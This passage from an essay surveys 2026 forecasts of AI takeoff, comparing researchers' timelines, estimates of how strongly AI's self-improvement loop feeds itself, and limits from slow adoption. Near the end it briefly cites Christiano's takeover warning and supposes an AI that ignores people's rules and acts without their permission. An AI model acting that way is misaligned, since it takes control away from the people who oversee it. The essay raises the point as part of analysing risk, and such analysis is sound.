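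Ngo expects history to repeat itself. In a comment that Lambert quotes, he predicts that people who now expect an intelligence explosion within a few years will be "directionally correct" but "factually wrong". By default, he expects no superintelligence within the next eight years, but he thinks AI will advance so fast that it will feel as if they had been right. He too sees bandwagoning in the shift towards short timelines.

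Past false alarms are a reason for caution about the current one, but they are weak evidence against it. Many earlier warnings were about misuse or open-source models, not how fast AI would improve, and forecasters have more often underestimated that speed than overestimated it. METR's assessment, which came out after Ngo and Lambert wrote, also gives outsiders a reason for concern that doesn't depend on the mood in San Francisco.

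Dates alone can make a researcher seem to expect a more gradual takeoff than he does. Lambert had GPT-6 Astra summarise the forecasts that O'Neill, Millidge and Schulman gave Patel in September 2026. Each forecast counts from the date of the interview.

| Milestone | O'Neill | Millidge | Schulman |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does a month of ordinary office work remotely | 1 year, or 2 if it must use a browser | 3 years for all of it, 80–90% sooner | 1 year for an uneven version |
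| AI makes AI researchers ten times as productive | 5–10 years | No date of his own, but finds 2 years plausible | 2 years |
| AI surpasses top experts at all work done on computers | 5–10 years | 5 years where companies focus, perhaps longer elsewhere | 3–4 years |

O'Neill's dates are late, but he gives the same range for the last two milestones, and Schulman puts them only one or two years apart. None of the three clearly predicts a takeoff lasting decades.

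According to a Chinese summary of their conversation, Patel asked Schulman why there might have been no explosion by 2036. Schulman pointed to a familiar cycle in which a new model amazes people at first but starts to seem dim once they have used it for a while. He thinks this cycle could repeat more often than people expect, because poor judgement still limits what models can do in research and engineering.

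### What Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about

Erdil's forecast is easier to compare with the fast ones because he gives probabilities. In his November 2026 discussion with Kokotajlo, he put the chance that AI would be better than every human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Patel, the host, had expected a debate but found that they agreed on a lot. Erdil and Kokotajlo both thought that their probabilities were not hugely different and that society needs a workable plan in either case.

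Erdil traced most of the gap to a software-driven explosion. In this scenario, the stock of chips is fixed and the amount of non-synthetic data is roughly fixed. Better AI would have to use these resources so much more efficiently that the feedback loop continued through many factors of ten before it stopped, which might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil puts the chance of this in the next three years at 10 to 20 percent, and thinks the evidence isn't good enough to justify a high probability.

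Erdil's estimate of 10 to 20 percent is less sceptical than it sounds. Davidson and Houlden give about 20 percent for a similar explosion, and Erdil's figure also has to allow for the chance that AI can't do all AI research within three years. The comparison is rough because Erdil described the speed loosely, but it suggests that Kokotajlo is further from the published estimates than Erdil is.

Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that a company will fully automate AI research in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. After that, he expects progress to accelerate, probably by a lot, and AI's current weaknesses, such as how much data it needs to learn, to disappear fairly quickly.

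Whether Erdil or Kokotajlo is right could depend on AI's need for large amounts of data, which Davidson and Reed also disagree about. Without a way to learn from far less data, AI might get better at research and still be unable to surpass experts in most other fields. We can't tell from Erdil's or Kokotajlo's overall probability how likely he thinks such a method is.

Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he also gives a 20 percent chance of superhuman AI before 2029. These forecasts are compatible if he thinks the loop might take off soon but otherwise expects a long wait for more chips, data and ideas. His views have changed since 2025, when he expected it to take until about 2045 for AI to be able to do everything a remote worker does.

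Kokotajlo could reply that missing evidence doesn't favour a low probability any more than a high one. Nobody can observe a fully automated AI company before one exists. But a forecast of more than 50 percent needs stronger support, because several uncertain things would all have to happen within about two years. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the company's compute was growing too. Erdil's objection therefore still holds, though evidence that progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips would greatly weaken it.

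For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots for simple tasks such as folding laundry at about human speed. These predictions will provide an early test of their views, though even the AI Erdil expects would be remarkable progress. Patel treats quickly mastering an unfamiliar game as a sign of general learning ability, but an AI could meet Erdil's standard after far more practice than a person needs.

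### Naam's estimate of the loop's strength

In September 2026, Naam estimated that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He argues that AI progress already needs exponentially more resources just to keep its pace, and may also need better AI to do so. He also saw no sign of runaway acceleration in the data.

The strength of a feedback loop is how much further improvement each unit of improvement causes. At a strength of 1, the loop sustains itself. Naam's estimate implies that the current strength is between 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.2, an initial improvement of 10 units leads to another 2, then 0.4, and so on, until the effect dies out at a total of 12.5 units, a quarter more than without AI's help.

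Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation gives 9 percent per index point against the 15 percent needed, which implies a much higher strength of about 0.6. At that strength, the same 10 units would eventually lead to 25. Both estimates are below 1, so under either one the loop can't yet sustain itself. But a strength of 0.6 needs to rise by only two-thirds to reach 1, and recent improvements in AI tools could plausibly cause that.

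The strongest evidence against Naam's figure appeared after he published. METR's central estimates imply that AI's help has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, whereas a loop with a strength of 0.2 would make it only 1.25 times as fast in the long run. Naam could still be right if the speedup is partly temporary, since a sudden improvement in tools can raise the pace for a year or so by more than the loop could sustain. He could also be right if much of the acceleration came from extra compute for experiments, in which case AI's own contribution might be closer to a factor of 1.3.

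Naam's claim that there was no acceleration now looks doubtful, at least for Anthropic. His argument about the cost of keeping up the pace still holds, and Cotra makes a similar one. Naam says he could be wrong, notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and calls for better data.

### Fast progress in AI, slow effects

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that are often made together: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will then transform the world very fast. Each claim concerns both the direction of change and its speed, so a person can accept the direction of all three and still reject the speed of any of them.

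In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take automated AI research seriously but don't assume that it will lead to superintelligence. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's abilities, because companies, schools and governments take time to change how they work.

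Besides their argument about organisations, they have a doubt about AI progress itself, where they see a "growing chasm" between tasks a computer can check and open-ended ones. Patel's reply doesn't require the gap to close. He says GPT-6 is still a narrow intelligence, able to solve a Millennium Prize problem but not to edit his videos, yet it does almost everything far better than GPT-3. He expects that if automated research brought as much progress again within a single year, AI would have much more general abilities. About six years separated the two models, so he is imagining roughly a sixfold acceleration.

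He is right that the weakest skills can improve while the gap grows, and progress on METR's judgement tests fits this pattern. But the earlier improvement also came from new data, more chips and feedback from millions of users, so faster research on algorithms might not speed up progress on open-ended skills by the same factor. The chasm therefore remains a serious objection to the prediction that AI will surpass experts in most fields within a year or two, and a weaker objection to predictions of fast progress in AI research.

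*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* expects AI companies to improve their systems faster and faster, but does not expect an ever-accelerating wider economy within this decade. The author describes an AI whose owner tells it to invent and mass-produce a cure for Alzheimer's disease. This AI pays a second to build a data centre, the second pays a third to mine the metals, and the third pays a fourth to build a fusion reactor for the mines. Machines could carry out 99.9 percent of this activity without waiting for human customers, but they would still have to obtain land and permits, connect to power grids and show that the drug was safe.

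Like the limits that Chollet and Amodei describe, most of these obstacles lie outside AI research, so takeoff could end before most of the economy had adapted to the AI that existed when takeoff began. The essay also assumes that AI will follow instructions. Christiano doubts this when he warns of a takeover, and an AI that ignored people's rules might also act without their permission.

Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, questions whether the debate over AI safety should centre on an intelligence explosion. When he published Naam's essay, he wrote that the AI of 2040 would look godlike whether or not an explosion happened in 2027. A gradual takeoff would give people more time to prepare, but the resulting AI could be just as powerful.

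Slow adoption could still delay AI progress indirectly. AI companies need revenue from customers to fund larger training runs, and they learn from customers where their models fail. If hospitals and banks adopted AI slowly, these companies would have less money for chips and less real-world data, and better algorithms might not make up for the missing data. This could add years to a takeoff that needed new data centres.
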